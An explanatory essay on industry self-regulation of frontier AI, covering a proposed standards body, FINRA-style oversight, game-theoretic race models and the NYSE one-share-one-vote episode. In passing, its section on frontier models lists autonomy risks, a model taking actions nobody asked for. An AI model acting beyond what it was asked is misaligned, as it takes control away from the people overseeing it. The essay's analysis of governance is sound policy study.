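# When industry self-regulation of AI deployment holds and when it races to the bottom

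## What industry self-regulation is and what it is asked to do

Industry self-regulation means rules for an industry that its own firms write or enforce, either directly or through a body they fund. American stockbrokers have worked under such rules since the 1930s, and nuclear plant operators and chemical makers have built their own versions. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a similar body for artificial intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an organization to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The three companies hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 without government oversight (Stan, *Google,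 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The practical question about an industry body is whether it would stop a member from doing something profitable that harms other people. Much of what these bodies do, such as publishing guidance, training staff and speaking for the industry in public, can be useful but doesn't require any firm to give up money it could have made.

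### Frontier models and deployment standards

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly describes the "covered frontier models" of current US policy as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so a rule for frontier models applies to different products each year. These models are a concern because of the damage they could do outside the company that sells them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, lists cyber offense, biological misuse and autonomy among the risks. A model might help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen, or it might take actions that nobody asked for.

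Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether by selling access to the public or by running it inside the company. A deployment standard is a rule about what a developer must test, disclose or restrict before or while a model is in use. Some developers already agree to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, evaluate their models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A standard could make this practice compulsory.

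Some deployment standards cost a company far more than others. At the White House in September 2026, technology companies accepted a voluntary accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists its four layers: internal controls on how models behave, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive everyone's reports. In December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor is cheap for a company of this size, but holding back a finished model until the auditor is satisfied could be very expensive, and the December timetable does not require this.

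### Four arrangements

People use the word "self-regulation" for at least four arrangements, which differ mainly in what happens to a firm that breaks the rules.

The weakest form of self-regulation is a single firm's pledge. The firm writes it, interprets it and can withdraw it. Anthropic guaranteed certain safety measures for its new model releases, then dropped the guarantee. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic risked embarrassment and perhaps some goodwill, but no outside body could hold it to the promise.

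Under a trade association's code, several firms make the same promise. The closest example in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management among its members. According to Thomas, every major American frontier developer except xAI is a member. A shared code makes it easier to see which firms have fallen behind, and it lets firms act together. But the Forum has no legal authority, and a company that dislikes its work can stay out, as xAI has.

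The third arrangement is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that can inspect its members and punish them. US nuclear operators created one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. No government agency supervises the institute, though the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closely monitors the plants. SAFA would belong in this group if its founders let it impose real penalties. They have not yet set out its enforcement powers, and without any it would look more like a trade association with a testing program.

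In supervised self-regulation, a government agency oversees the SRO. The agency approves the SRO's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and can act in its place. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. The AI companies say they are drawing on FINRA, but the plan for SAFA leaves out the government agency.

### How a supervised SRO works

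The US system dates from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress let the stock exchanges go on governing themselves and gave a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), powers to hold in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes what came next. The Maloney Act extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and FINRA's predecessor grew out of it. Gaps then appeared between what the private bodies did and what the market needed. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change their rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly.

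An SRO must register with the government before it can regulate anyone. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC publishes notice of the application and lets interested people submit evidence and arguments. The SEC also sets conditions on how the organization governs itself. Currently, a majority of FINRA's directors must be independent of the industry.

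Every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, which gives FINRA more than 3,000 member firms. A broker who dislikes a FINRA rule can avoid it only by leaving the business. Companies that sell shares to the public, by contrast, can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which are also SROs and have different rules.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to supervise their employees' text messages more closely. Its staff and board draft the rule within limits the SEC has set. A minor change takes effect on publication, and for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A wholesale revision takes effect only after the public has commented and the SEC has approved it, which often takes a few months. Thomas points out that both routes are much faster than passing a law or waiting for courts to settle a question.

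Once the rule is in force, FINRA monitors its members, sends examiners to inspect them and investigates suspected breaches. A firm that ignored its employees' messages might have to pay a fine or compensate its customers. For serious misconduct, FINRA can suspend a firm or a person, or bar them from the industry permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case if FINRA does nothing.

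The order of these steps matters most when the penalty is expulsion, because a broker expelled from FINRA can no longer do business. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. US courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials have the final say, so more severe private penalties need more government oversight.

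AI does not yet have a counterpart to this structure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

### Why leave the work to industry, and why not

The usual case for self-regulation starts with expertise. The people who understand a new product best tend to work for the firms that make it, and much of what they know is never written down. Thomas argues that this is especially true of AI, where training methods and safety test results are trade secrets and government salary rules make it hard to hire people who could interpret them. The second argument is speed. Rules for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and a legislature can't rewrite a statute for every new model.

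Self-regulation can also draw on industry money. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion comes from the industry and is almost as large as the SEC's. Hassabis concluded that companies would likely have to provide most of the funding for AI testing too, because it needs expensive computing as well as expensive people. A less discussed advantage of supervised bodies is antitrust protection. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break antitrust law, but a statute that sets up an SRO can protect them while they agree on common standards.

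These arguments are good, but they support self-regulation for some tasks better than for others. Expertise is a much stronger reason to let companies' engineers design a test than to let the companies decide whether a model that fails it goes on sale. The Cato Institute essay makes a similar division. It leaves research, testing and auditing to private bodies, but has a federal agency either impose sanctions and bans itself or promptly review them. It also notes that each layer of approval and appeal that makes a private regulator accountable takes away some of the speed that was the reason for having one.

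The usual objection to self-regulation is conflict of interest, since a self-regulator gets its money, its staff and often its directors from the firms it is supposed to restrain. The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release*, which sought public comment on the whole system, described such conflicts as inherent in self-regulation. It also reported that competition among markets for listings and trading volume had put pressure on self-regulators' regulatory work and funding. An exchange earns fees from the companies it lists, so every strict rule carries some risk of losing a company to a rival. The release also raised a newer concern about exchanges that had become for-profit companies with shareholders.

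When the conflict of interest prevails, the result is capture, which means the firms control the regulator that exists to restrain them. Capture can happen without bribes or even bad faith. Examiners may hope to work for the firms they inspect, or a board may hear the industry's account of a problem so often that no other account seems realistic. Thomas replies that every form of regulation faces this danger, and that AI companies already shape policy through private lobbying, which a formal body with public comment would at least bring into the open. This is a fair point, but firms have influence within an SRO from the start, whereas they have to work to gain it over a government agency. Independent directors and a supervising agency are meant to offset that advantage, and both defenders and critics of the model can find plenty of evidence in FINRA's record.

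### Races to the bottom and to the top

Conflict of interest would be a problem even for an industry with a single firm. Competition adds the risk of a race to the bottom, in which each firm or regulator lowers its standards because rivals do or might. Merely expecting competitors to cut corners gives a company a reason to do so first.

According to Thomas, an AI company that spends longer on safety deploys its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors whose money it needs for the next generation of models. Besides Anthropic's dropped guarantee, the article cites OpenAI, which cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. A company that abandons a costly promise has good reason to blame its rivals, so competition may not explain every such decision. But the incentive is real, and no company can remove it alone.

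Private regulators can also race to the bottom. If firms can choose among several, a lenient one will attract members and fees. The Cato Institute essay favors competition among specialized AI evaluators but acknowledges this danger, so it proposes a federal minimum standard for all of them.

A race to the top is competition in which stricter standards attract customers or investors, so that standards rise. A company might list its shares on a demanding exchange because investors trust the companies there and pay more for their shares. A hospital might prefer an AI model that an independent auditor has examined. This requires buyers who can tell a strict standard from a lax one and who care about the difference. Buyers care most about harms that would fall on them. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its patients, but it has much less reason to pay extra so that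 the same model can't help a stranger build a weapon. Market pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for the risks that frontier developers describe as the gravest. Whether an industry races to the top or to the bottom depends partly on whether the rules cover every competitor and whether anyone notices a breach in time.

### Rules that restrain members and rules that exclude rivals

An industry body can have many rules and still restrain none of its members, because some rules mainly restrict outsiders. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that the biggest American developers were using safety as a cover for building a "cartel". The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

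Thomas thinks the danger is smaller in AI than in brokerage. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the expense of complying with safety rules would add little to the barrier that newcomers face. This seems right for a rich company that trains a frontier model from scratch, but it is less convincing when a rule depends on how a developer releases its models. If every developer had to be able to withdraw a model after release, companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply at almost no cost. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, could not comply at all. There may be a sound safety reason for such a rule, but the companies that sell access from their own servers would give up nothing by voting for it.

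An example of the second type is a rule that no member may release a frontier model until outside testers have had it for 60 days. Every member would lose two months of sales on each new model, and the one closest to release would lose the most. Only this type of rule tests whether an industry can restrain itself. Many real rules combine both types, so the text alone may not show which type a rule is. What has happened to the members is better evidence, especially whether a large one has ever had to delay, change or abandon something profitable because the body told it to. Penalties against small firms and outsiders are much weaker evidence, since a cartel would also want to impose them.

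## When restraint pays: six conditions and the models behind them

Every member of an AI industry body may prefer everyone keeping the 60-day testing rule to everyone rushing. But each would earn the most by releasing early while its rivals wait. Economists study such problems with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what the others did last time.

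### The repeated game

In each period a firm earns R if every firm follows the rule, B if it alone breaches the rule, and N if they all breach it. B is larger than R, and R is larger than N. Firms discount future income by a factor d per period, so if d is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. A breach stays hidden for k periods. Once the other firms see it, they abandon the rule for good, which game theorists call a grim trigger.

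A firm that always holds back earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A firm that breaches earns B for k periods and N from then on, which is worth

B(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k N/(1 − d).

Holding back pays at least as well when R ≥ B(1 − d^k) + d^k N. Rearranging gives the condition for restraint to last:

d^k ≥ (B − R)/(B − N).

The numerator is the extra income a firm earns in each period that its breach goes undetected. The denominator is the drop in its income once the others find out. So restraint lasts if the extra income is small compared with the drop, and if the drop comes soon enough for the firm to care about it.

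Suppose R is 10, B is 16 and N is 6, so that the fraction (B − R)/(B − N) is 0.6. If rivals notice a breach after one period, restraint lasts if d is at least 0.6. If they take three periods, d cubed must be at least 0.6, so d must be at least about 0.84.

If the industry body fines firms that breach, and the expected fine is 4 (for example, a 50% chance of a fine of 8), B falls to 12. With detection after one period, the threshold for d then falls to 2/6, or 0.33. An expected fine above 6 would exceed the gain from breaching, so even a firm that gave no weight to the future would comply.

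A competitor outside the agreement has the opposite effect. While the members wait for the testers, the outsider takes some of their customers, so waiting is worth less to them and R falls from 10 to 8. If B and N stay the same, the threshold rises to 8/10.

### When a firm expects the game to end

If a period lasts a few months, ordinary interest rates would put d well above 0.84. Restraint is more likely to fail because the firm is unsure the game will continue. If d is 0.9 but the game has only a 0.6 chance of continuing each period, the effective d is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. That is below the threshold of 0.6, so the firm breaches.

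This case matters for AI because some developers may expect a decisive lead, one that rivals can no longer close or retaliate against. A grim trigger deters a firm only while its rivals' responses can still hurt it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game played once, which weakens the reasons to cooperate. The paper also calls the idea of a definite finish line speculative, since AI companies might instead compete to stay ahead indefinitely. In either case, a firm acts on what it expects, so a company that believes it is about to win has the same reason to breach even if it is wrong.

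An expected fine of 4 would be enough to sustain restraint here, because 0.54 is above 0.33. But a regulator or other enforcer would have to be able to collect it from a company that had just pulled far ahead of everyone else.

### Trust among the firms

The formula shows when restraint can last once firms expect it of each other, but it doesn't guarantee that restraint will begin. If every firm expects the others to breach, holding back alone is usually the worst choice.

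Askell and her coauthors, all then at OpenAI, represent trust as the probability, p, that the other company will cooperate. Suppose a firm that holds back alone earns 2. In a single round, holding back is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and breaching is worth 16p + 6(1 − p). Breaching is worth more at every value of p, so no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice. If a penalty cuts the payoff from breaching alone to 8, holding back becomes better once p is above two-thirds. How much trust matters therefore depends on the payoffs.

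Askell and colleagues list five things that favor cooperation: trust, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a large loss when everyone defects. They think product liability, regulation and customers have already changed these payoffs in older industries, which may explain why drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety.

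### Why a members' body enforces too little

So far we have taken the fine as given. In a real SRO, the members have a say in how often it checks for breaches and how hard it punishes them. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this choice for an SRO that polices fraud by financial agents and aims to make its members as well off as possible.

A client hires an agent to make an investment and can't see how it turns out. If it does well, the agent can report a poor result and keep the difference. The client can rely on the self-regulatory organization (SRO) to investigate and punish such lies, or can offer the agent a success fee large enough to make honesty worthwhile. The less often the SRO investigates, the larger the fee has to be, and no agent can win business by accepting less, because the client would expect a cheaper agent to cheat. Lax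 enforcement therefore protects agents from price competition. They profit from it even though, in the basic model, the fees keep them all honest.

*The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the SRO sets lower penalties than customers would choose. The SRO might even investigate less if investigations became cheaper. It enforces more strictly when customers have better alternatives to its members.

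The SRO's choice changes if a government agency can also investigate. The agency acts after the SRO and wants clients to do well, but it has less information, so its investigations cost more. Clients bear that cost, and some of them take their business elsewhere. The SRO can avoid this by investigating just enough that the government has no reason to investigate further.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) illustrates the model with a main example in which an investigation costs the self-regulatory organization (SRO) 10 and the government 40. Without the threat of government action, the SRO investigates 32% of reports of a poor result, and the payoffs are 17 for its members and 7 for clients. Under the threat, it investigates 67%, the payoffs become 11 for members and 13 for clients, and the government does not investigate.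 If the SRO had stayed at 32%, the government would have added its own investigations and the members' payoff would have dropped to 10.

They then had 168 people in Prague play this game and some variants for ten rounds, with one player in each pair as the SRO and the other as the government. By the last few rounds, between 50% and 60% of the pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with 11% for random play in the simpler versions. The players in the government's role nearly always chose their best response. Those in the SRO's role had more trouble because they had to predict what the government would do. The results support the logic reasonably well, but the players had a table of exact payoffs and knew that the government could act. A real SRO has to guess whether an agency has the staff and the will to step in.

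An agency that never brings a case might therefore be a very effective threat or no threat at all, and we can't tell which from its case count. A better test is whether the agency would investigate more than the SRO does now if the SRO disappeared, because in the model the threat works only if it would.

Reiffen and Robe (2008), in *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, examine the SEC's worry about exchanges owned by shareholders. They extend the model and find that such an exchange often has more reason to police brokers than one owned by brokers, because it earns money when investors trade and has less interest in protecting brokers' fees. The incentive to enforce therefore depends partly on whose income the exchange is trying to protect, though their result covers only rules about how brokers treat customers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007),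 in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, find that an SRO's investigations can displace the penalties that a bad reputation would have imposed and can leave customers worse off, so adding a private enforcer isn't automatically an improvement.

### Models of an AI race

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success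 as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), capped at 1. When μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity e among five teams lowers the risk to 60%. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

More surprisingly, information increases the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same numbers, the risk rises from one-half to two-thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. This seems to conflict with the repeated game, where restraint depends on firms seeing what the others do, but the Oxford teams choose only once and can't respond to anything they learn later. Knowing how close a rival is can encourage a race,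 while finding out quickly whether a rival has broken a promise can help prevent one. An industry body could try to report broken promises without revealing too much about how close rivals are, though a safety test may well reveal both.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers and binding commitments improve the outcome in some cases.

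*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting, the danger that each firm's speed creates for others, and the contest for the prize. The distinction is useful because an agreement that weakens the contest may do little to reduce the danger to people outside the industry.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms watch and respond to each other, which they can do in the repeated game but not in the models just described. Two firms each choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms are racing when they develop at top speed, and pacing when they advance together no faster than safety knowledge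 does.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and safety advances at speed g. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is the same however far progress is ahead of safety. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium when firms see each other's progress immediately. Between these cutoffs, both lasting pacing and unconditional racing are possible. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

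In the middle range of risk, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. An industry body is probably most useful here, because it can help firms that already want to pace expect each other to do so. At low risk, the body would need penalties to get firms to pace.

Detection matters in the middle range too. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. Pacing then survives only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough, because a firm that races in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

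A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is more pessimistic about trust. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again. Racing until disaster becomes self-reinforcing if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection can hurt, since it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

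### Where the models may mislead

Most of these models have very few players, and the players are usually alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this about its two-player race, and also that it takes the growth rate of safety knowledge as given. Real AI companies differ in money, technical position and how dangerous they think the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the risk of disaster, but a company that thinks its rivals are exaggerating the risk will show little of the restraint their model predicts.

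In the models, a breach is also easy to recognize. But a company might give testers a model for the full 60 days and withhold the tools they need, and its rivals could reasonably disagree about whether it had kept the rule. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about their own analysis, adding that companies may underinvest in safety without meaning to. They treat companies as purely profit-seeking only as a worst case, and they warn that describing companies this way can make them behave this way.

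Under a grim trigger, the other AI companies punish one company's early release by releasing early themselves, which is exactly what the public wanted to avoid. A mistaken accusation could set this off. Fines and suspensions are much better for the public because the other members can keep following the rule.

Finally, R, B and N measure the firms' income. A price-fixing cartel could use the same arithmetic to work out whether its members will stick to the agreed price. Restraint that lasts may be too weak to protect the public, or it may protect only the members. The fraud model also leaves out harm to third parties, since its victims are all customers who can take their business elsewhere.

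### The six conditions

These models suggest six conditions to look for in a real industry. An industry may not need all six, since a strong one can partly make up for one that is missing.

Shared exposure is the degree to which one member's failure harms the other members. If the collapse of restraint would leave each firm with a payoff of 2 instead of 6, the threshold in the repeated game falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. Nuclear operators are the usual example, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. The test is how much a member's competitors would lose if it caused a serious accident. They might gain customers instead, in which case the condition fails.

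Coverage is the share of competitors bound by the rules. Counting members can mislead, because one strong outsider may take more business than ten weak ones. Coverage matters because of its effect on R, so we need to know who can sell a competing product without following the rules and how much business the members would lose to them.

Even full membership means little if members can leave whenever a rule becomes expensive. Costly exit means that a member would lose a lot by leaving the body or switching to a laxer one. Suppose a firm that breaches can move to a lenient body and earn 9 in each later period instead of 6. The threshold for d then rises to about 0.86. Companies have this kind of easy exit when stock exchanges compete for their listings. The test for this condition is how much a member would lose by leaving tomorrow.

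Timely detection means that others see a breach before the firm has collected the gain from it. This is the k in the formula, and it is hard to replace because neither a fine nor retaliation can start until somebody notices the breach. For a frontier model, the relevant breach may happen inside the company months before release. The test is how soon the body would find out, and how much of the profit the firm would already have made by then.

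A sanction is sufficient when the expected penalty is larger than the gain from a breach. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the firm pays it, so a large maximum fine may deter very little. In the repeated game, an expected fine of 4 against a gain of 6 still helped, but only because the firm also cared about its future income. A useful test is whether a large member that broke the most expensive rule would end up poorer as a result.

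A backstop is an outside authority that can and will act if the self-regulator does not. It matters most for sanctions and detection, because a self-regulator that serves its members will choose too little of both when left alone. The authority needs the legal power to step in, and members need a reason to believe it would use that power. A government that has the power but depends on the industry for all its information may meet only the first requirement.

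## Stock exchanges competing for company listings

A stock exchange's listing standards are the conditions a company must meet to list its shares there and keep them listed. The companies bound by these standards are also the exchange's customers, since they pay it fees and trading in their shares brings it more income.

Some listing standards keep listings profitable for the exchange. In the early 2000s the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) would consider removing a company with fewer than 400 shareholders, since shares that hardly trade earn the exchange very little. Other standards protect the exchange's reputation. *Down and Out in the Stock Market* (Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio, 2003) describes a listing as a signal that investors can rely on, and the signal loses its value if the exchange lets every company stay. So an exchange has its own reasons to be strict, even though it may lose a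 listing as a result.

An exchange has less power over the companies it lists than over its member brokers. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990), Congress gave exchanges government authority to fine and expel their members, but listed companies aren't members. An exchange's main sanction against a company is to delist it, or remove its shares from the list. This threat is weak if another exchange would readily list the company, and delisting a company also means losing its fees.

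Few companies moved to escape a rule. According to Macey and his coauthors, nearly all voluntary moves between American markets were up to the NYSE from Nasdaq or the American Stock Exchange (Amex). The one exception they give is Aeroflex, which left the NYSE for Nasdaq in 2000. But the number of moves understates the pressure on exchanges, because an exchange that gives in to a threat to leave keeps the company. An exchange can also lose companies that would otherwise have joined later.

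### One share, one vote

The best-documented case concerns shareholders' votes. In 1925 the NYSE decided to list Dodge Brothers, a carmaker that had sold the public $130 million of bonds, preferred stock and nonvoting common shares. An investment bank controlled the company through voting shares that had cost it only $2.25 million. After a public outcry, the NYSE announced in January 1926 that it would look carefully at voting control, and by 1940 it had a rule against listing any nonvoting common stock. The policy became known as "one share, one vote".

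The policy lasted about sixty years, but for most of that time few companies wanted to break it. *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4* (Bainbridge, 1991) cites a survey that found only 30 companies with nonvoting or dual-class common stock on American secondary markets between 1940 and 1978. Dual-class companies have two types of common share with different voting power. When Ford wanted to list with two classes in 1956, the NYSE made an exception.

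Dual-class shares became popular again in the 1980s because managers feared hostile takeovers, and a buyer can't remove managers who control most of the votes. Suppose the managers own 10 of a company's 100 ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. The company gives every shareholder one new Class B share, with ten votes, for each ordinary share. Shareholders must convert Class B shares into ordinary shares before selling them. Outside investors gradually convert and sell their Class B shares, while the managers keep theirs. If the outsiders convert all of them, the managers end up with 110 of the 290 votes, or 38%, though they still own only 10% of the company.

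### The NYSE stops enforcing its rule

In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The NYSE's rule required it to delist any company that did this, but the exchange suspended enforcement. Macey and colleagues report that General Motors and Dow Jones had threatened to move to Nasdaq, which had no voting rule and was run by the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Amex had a weaker rule that let companies create a second class with up to ten times the votes of the first.

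The NYSE could easily detect violations, because companies announce a new class of shares publicly and their shareholders vote on it. But its rules did not cover companies listed on rival exchanges, and a company could move to one without losing much, so delisting was not a sufficient sanction against a company as large as General Motors.

The exchange then spent two years looking for a solution. In August 1984 a committee surveyed more than 3,200 of the exchange's constituents. Only 13% replied, and they heavily favored allowing two classes of stock if shareholders approved. In June 1985 the NYSE met with Amex, the NASD and the SEC chairman to discuss a common standard. The NYSE's chairman, John Phelan, later recalled at a public SEC hearing that the other markets were unwilling or unable to adopt one share, one vote (*New York Stock Exchange's Proposal Amending "One Share, One Vote" Rule*,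 1986). Members of Congress introduced bills to impose the rule on all markets, but these had not resolved the matter by the end of 1986. By then more than 29 companies had created shares with unequal votes.

The NYSE's *Proposed Rules Changes* (1986) asked the SEC for permission to relax the exchange's one share, one vote policy. Under the proposal, a listed company could create shares with unequal voting rights if a majority of its independent directors and the holders of a majority of all public shareholders' votes approved. These conditions were stricter than state law and the rules of any other market. The NYSE added that it still believed in one share, one vote but might be unable to maintain it on its own.

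The hearing that December was an unusually open discussion of a race to the bottom. The Los Angeles Times' *Reluctant Exchanges Back End to 1 Share, 1 Vote Rule* reports that Phelan blamed the weaker rules at competing markets. Amex chairman Arthur Levitt predicted that several hundred of America's largest companies would take votes away from their shareholders if the NYSE's proposal went through. He was willing to raise Amex's standard only if Nasdaq's companies had to meet it too. NASD chairman Gordon Macklin saw no evidence that Nasdaq needed a rule, since 95% of the stocks traded over the counter already followed one share, one vote.

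Competition was probably the main reason the NYSE changed its position. Phelan asked the SEC not to focus only on competition, because many listed companies wanted more flexibility to raise money and their shareholders had approved the new shares. An exchange might reasonably hesitate to overrule them. But Phelan also told the SEC that the NYSE would accept a mandatory one-share-one-vote rule for every large company on every market. The NYSE would hardly have offered this if it simply thought its rule was outdated.

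### The SEC steps in and loses in court

The SEC did not approve the NYSE's proposal. In July 1988 it adopted Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges and the NASD from listing any company that took action to nullify, restrict or disparately reduce the votes of its existing shareholders, even if the shareholders had agreed. The SEC thought a collective action problem might lead shareholders to approve a proposal that hurt them, since someone with a few hundred shares has little reason to study the plan or organize against it. Bainbridge instead attributes the problem to the managers' conflict of interest when they propose a plan that secures their own jobs.

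The rule supplied the two conditions that the NYSE had lacked, almost complete coverage and a strong deterrent to leaving. Only two small exchanges, Intermountain and Spokane, fell outside it. A company that took votes from its shareholders would now lose access to every major American market, so the threat to delist was much more serious than it had been in 1984.

But Rule 19c-4 was narrower than the NYSE's old policy. A company could still sell shares with unequal votes when it went public, and it could later issue a new class with fewer votes than the existing shares. According to the Los Angeles Times' *1-Share, 1-Vote Securities Rule Adopted by SEC*, lawyers expected these exemptions to protect the listings of Times Mirror, which owned the newspaper, and of other media companies with similar structures.

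The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in June 1990. The court held that Congress had given the SEC power over what companies tell shareholders before a vote and over how voting works, but had left the distribution of votes mostly to state law. It did not object to equal voting as a policy. The SEC had also argued that it could stop exchanges from competing by lowering their voting standards. The court saw no obvious limit to this argument, because the SEC could use it to take over all of corporate law for any company that wanted access to national markets.

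After the court struck down Rule 19c-4, the exchanges didn't immediately return to the position of 1984. The NYSE kept the rule's provisions, which it had written into its own rules. The NASD, which had resisted any standard in 1986, applied a similar one to larger Nasdaq companies. This suggests that exchanges don't always lower their standards as soon as they can, though it is hard to tell why these two didn't. Because their rules were similar, neither had much reason to fear losing listings to the other. Hostile takeovers had also become rarer, and the court had left open the possibility that the SEC could find another legal basis for its rule.

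### The common rule of 1994

By 1994 Levitt was chairman of the SEC. In a February memo to clients, the takeover lawyer Lipton (1994) reported that the agency had asked the NYSE, Amex and the NASD to adopt a uniform voting rule. The memo's wording is nearly identical to that of the rule the three bodies proposed that summer. The SEC nevertheless described the proposals as independent in its *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994). The distinction mattered legally because the court had stopped the SEC from imposing such a rule, but the exchanges could still propose one and the SEC could approve it.

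The new rule again protected existing shareholders. A listed company couldn't, for example, create a new class of shares with extra votes or give more votes to people who had held their shares longer. It also couldn't offer shareholders a higher dividend in exchange for giving up votes.

The three markets also agreed on how to treat one another's decisions, which made it harder for a company to switch markets to get a better one. If one market delisted a company for breaking the rule, the others would refuse to list it. A company that had already asked its own market about a planned share issue couldn't seek a better answer from another. If it left voluntarily, issued the shares and then applied to another market, that market would generally reject it. Any system of competing private regulators, including those proposed for AI, would need a similar agreement to keep firms from escaping a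 penalty by switching regulators.

The SEC acted as a backstop by reviewing appeals from companies and inspecting the exchanges. The court's decision still limited the SEC's power to write voting standards itself, but the agency could take action against an exchange that failed to enforce its own rule, as the NYSE had done in 1984.

To get this agreement, the markets settled on a weaker standard than the NYSE's original policy. Companies could go public with two classes of shares and later issue more of the class with extra votes. Rule 19c-4 had generally prevented such issues if they further reduced other shareholders' voting power. The Houston Firemen's Relief and Retirement Fund objected, and asked for a limit of ten votes to one and guaranteed board seats for holders of the shares with fewer votes. The SEC answered that investors in dual-class companies know what they are buying. The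 new standard also allowed foreign companies to use any voting structure that their home country's law did not prohibit.

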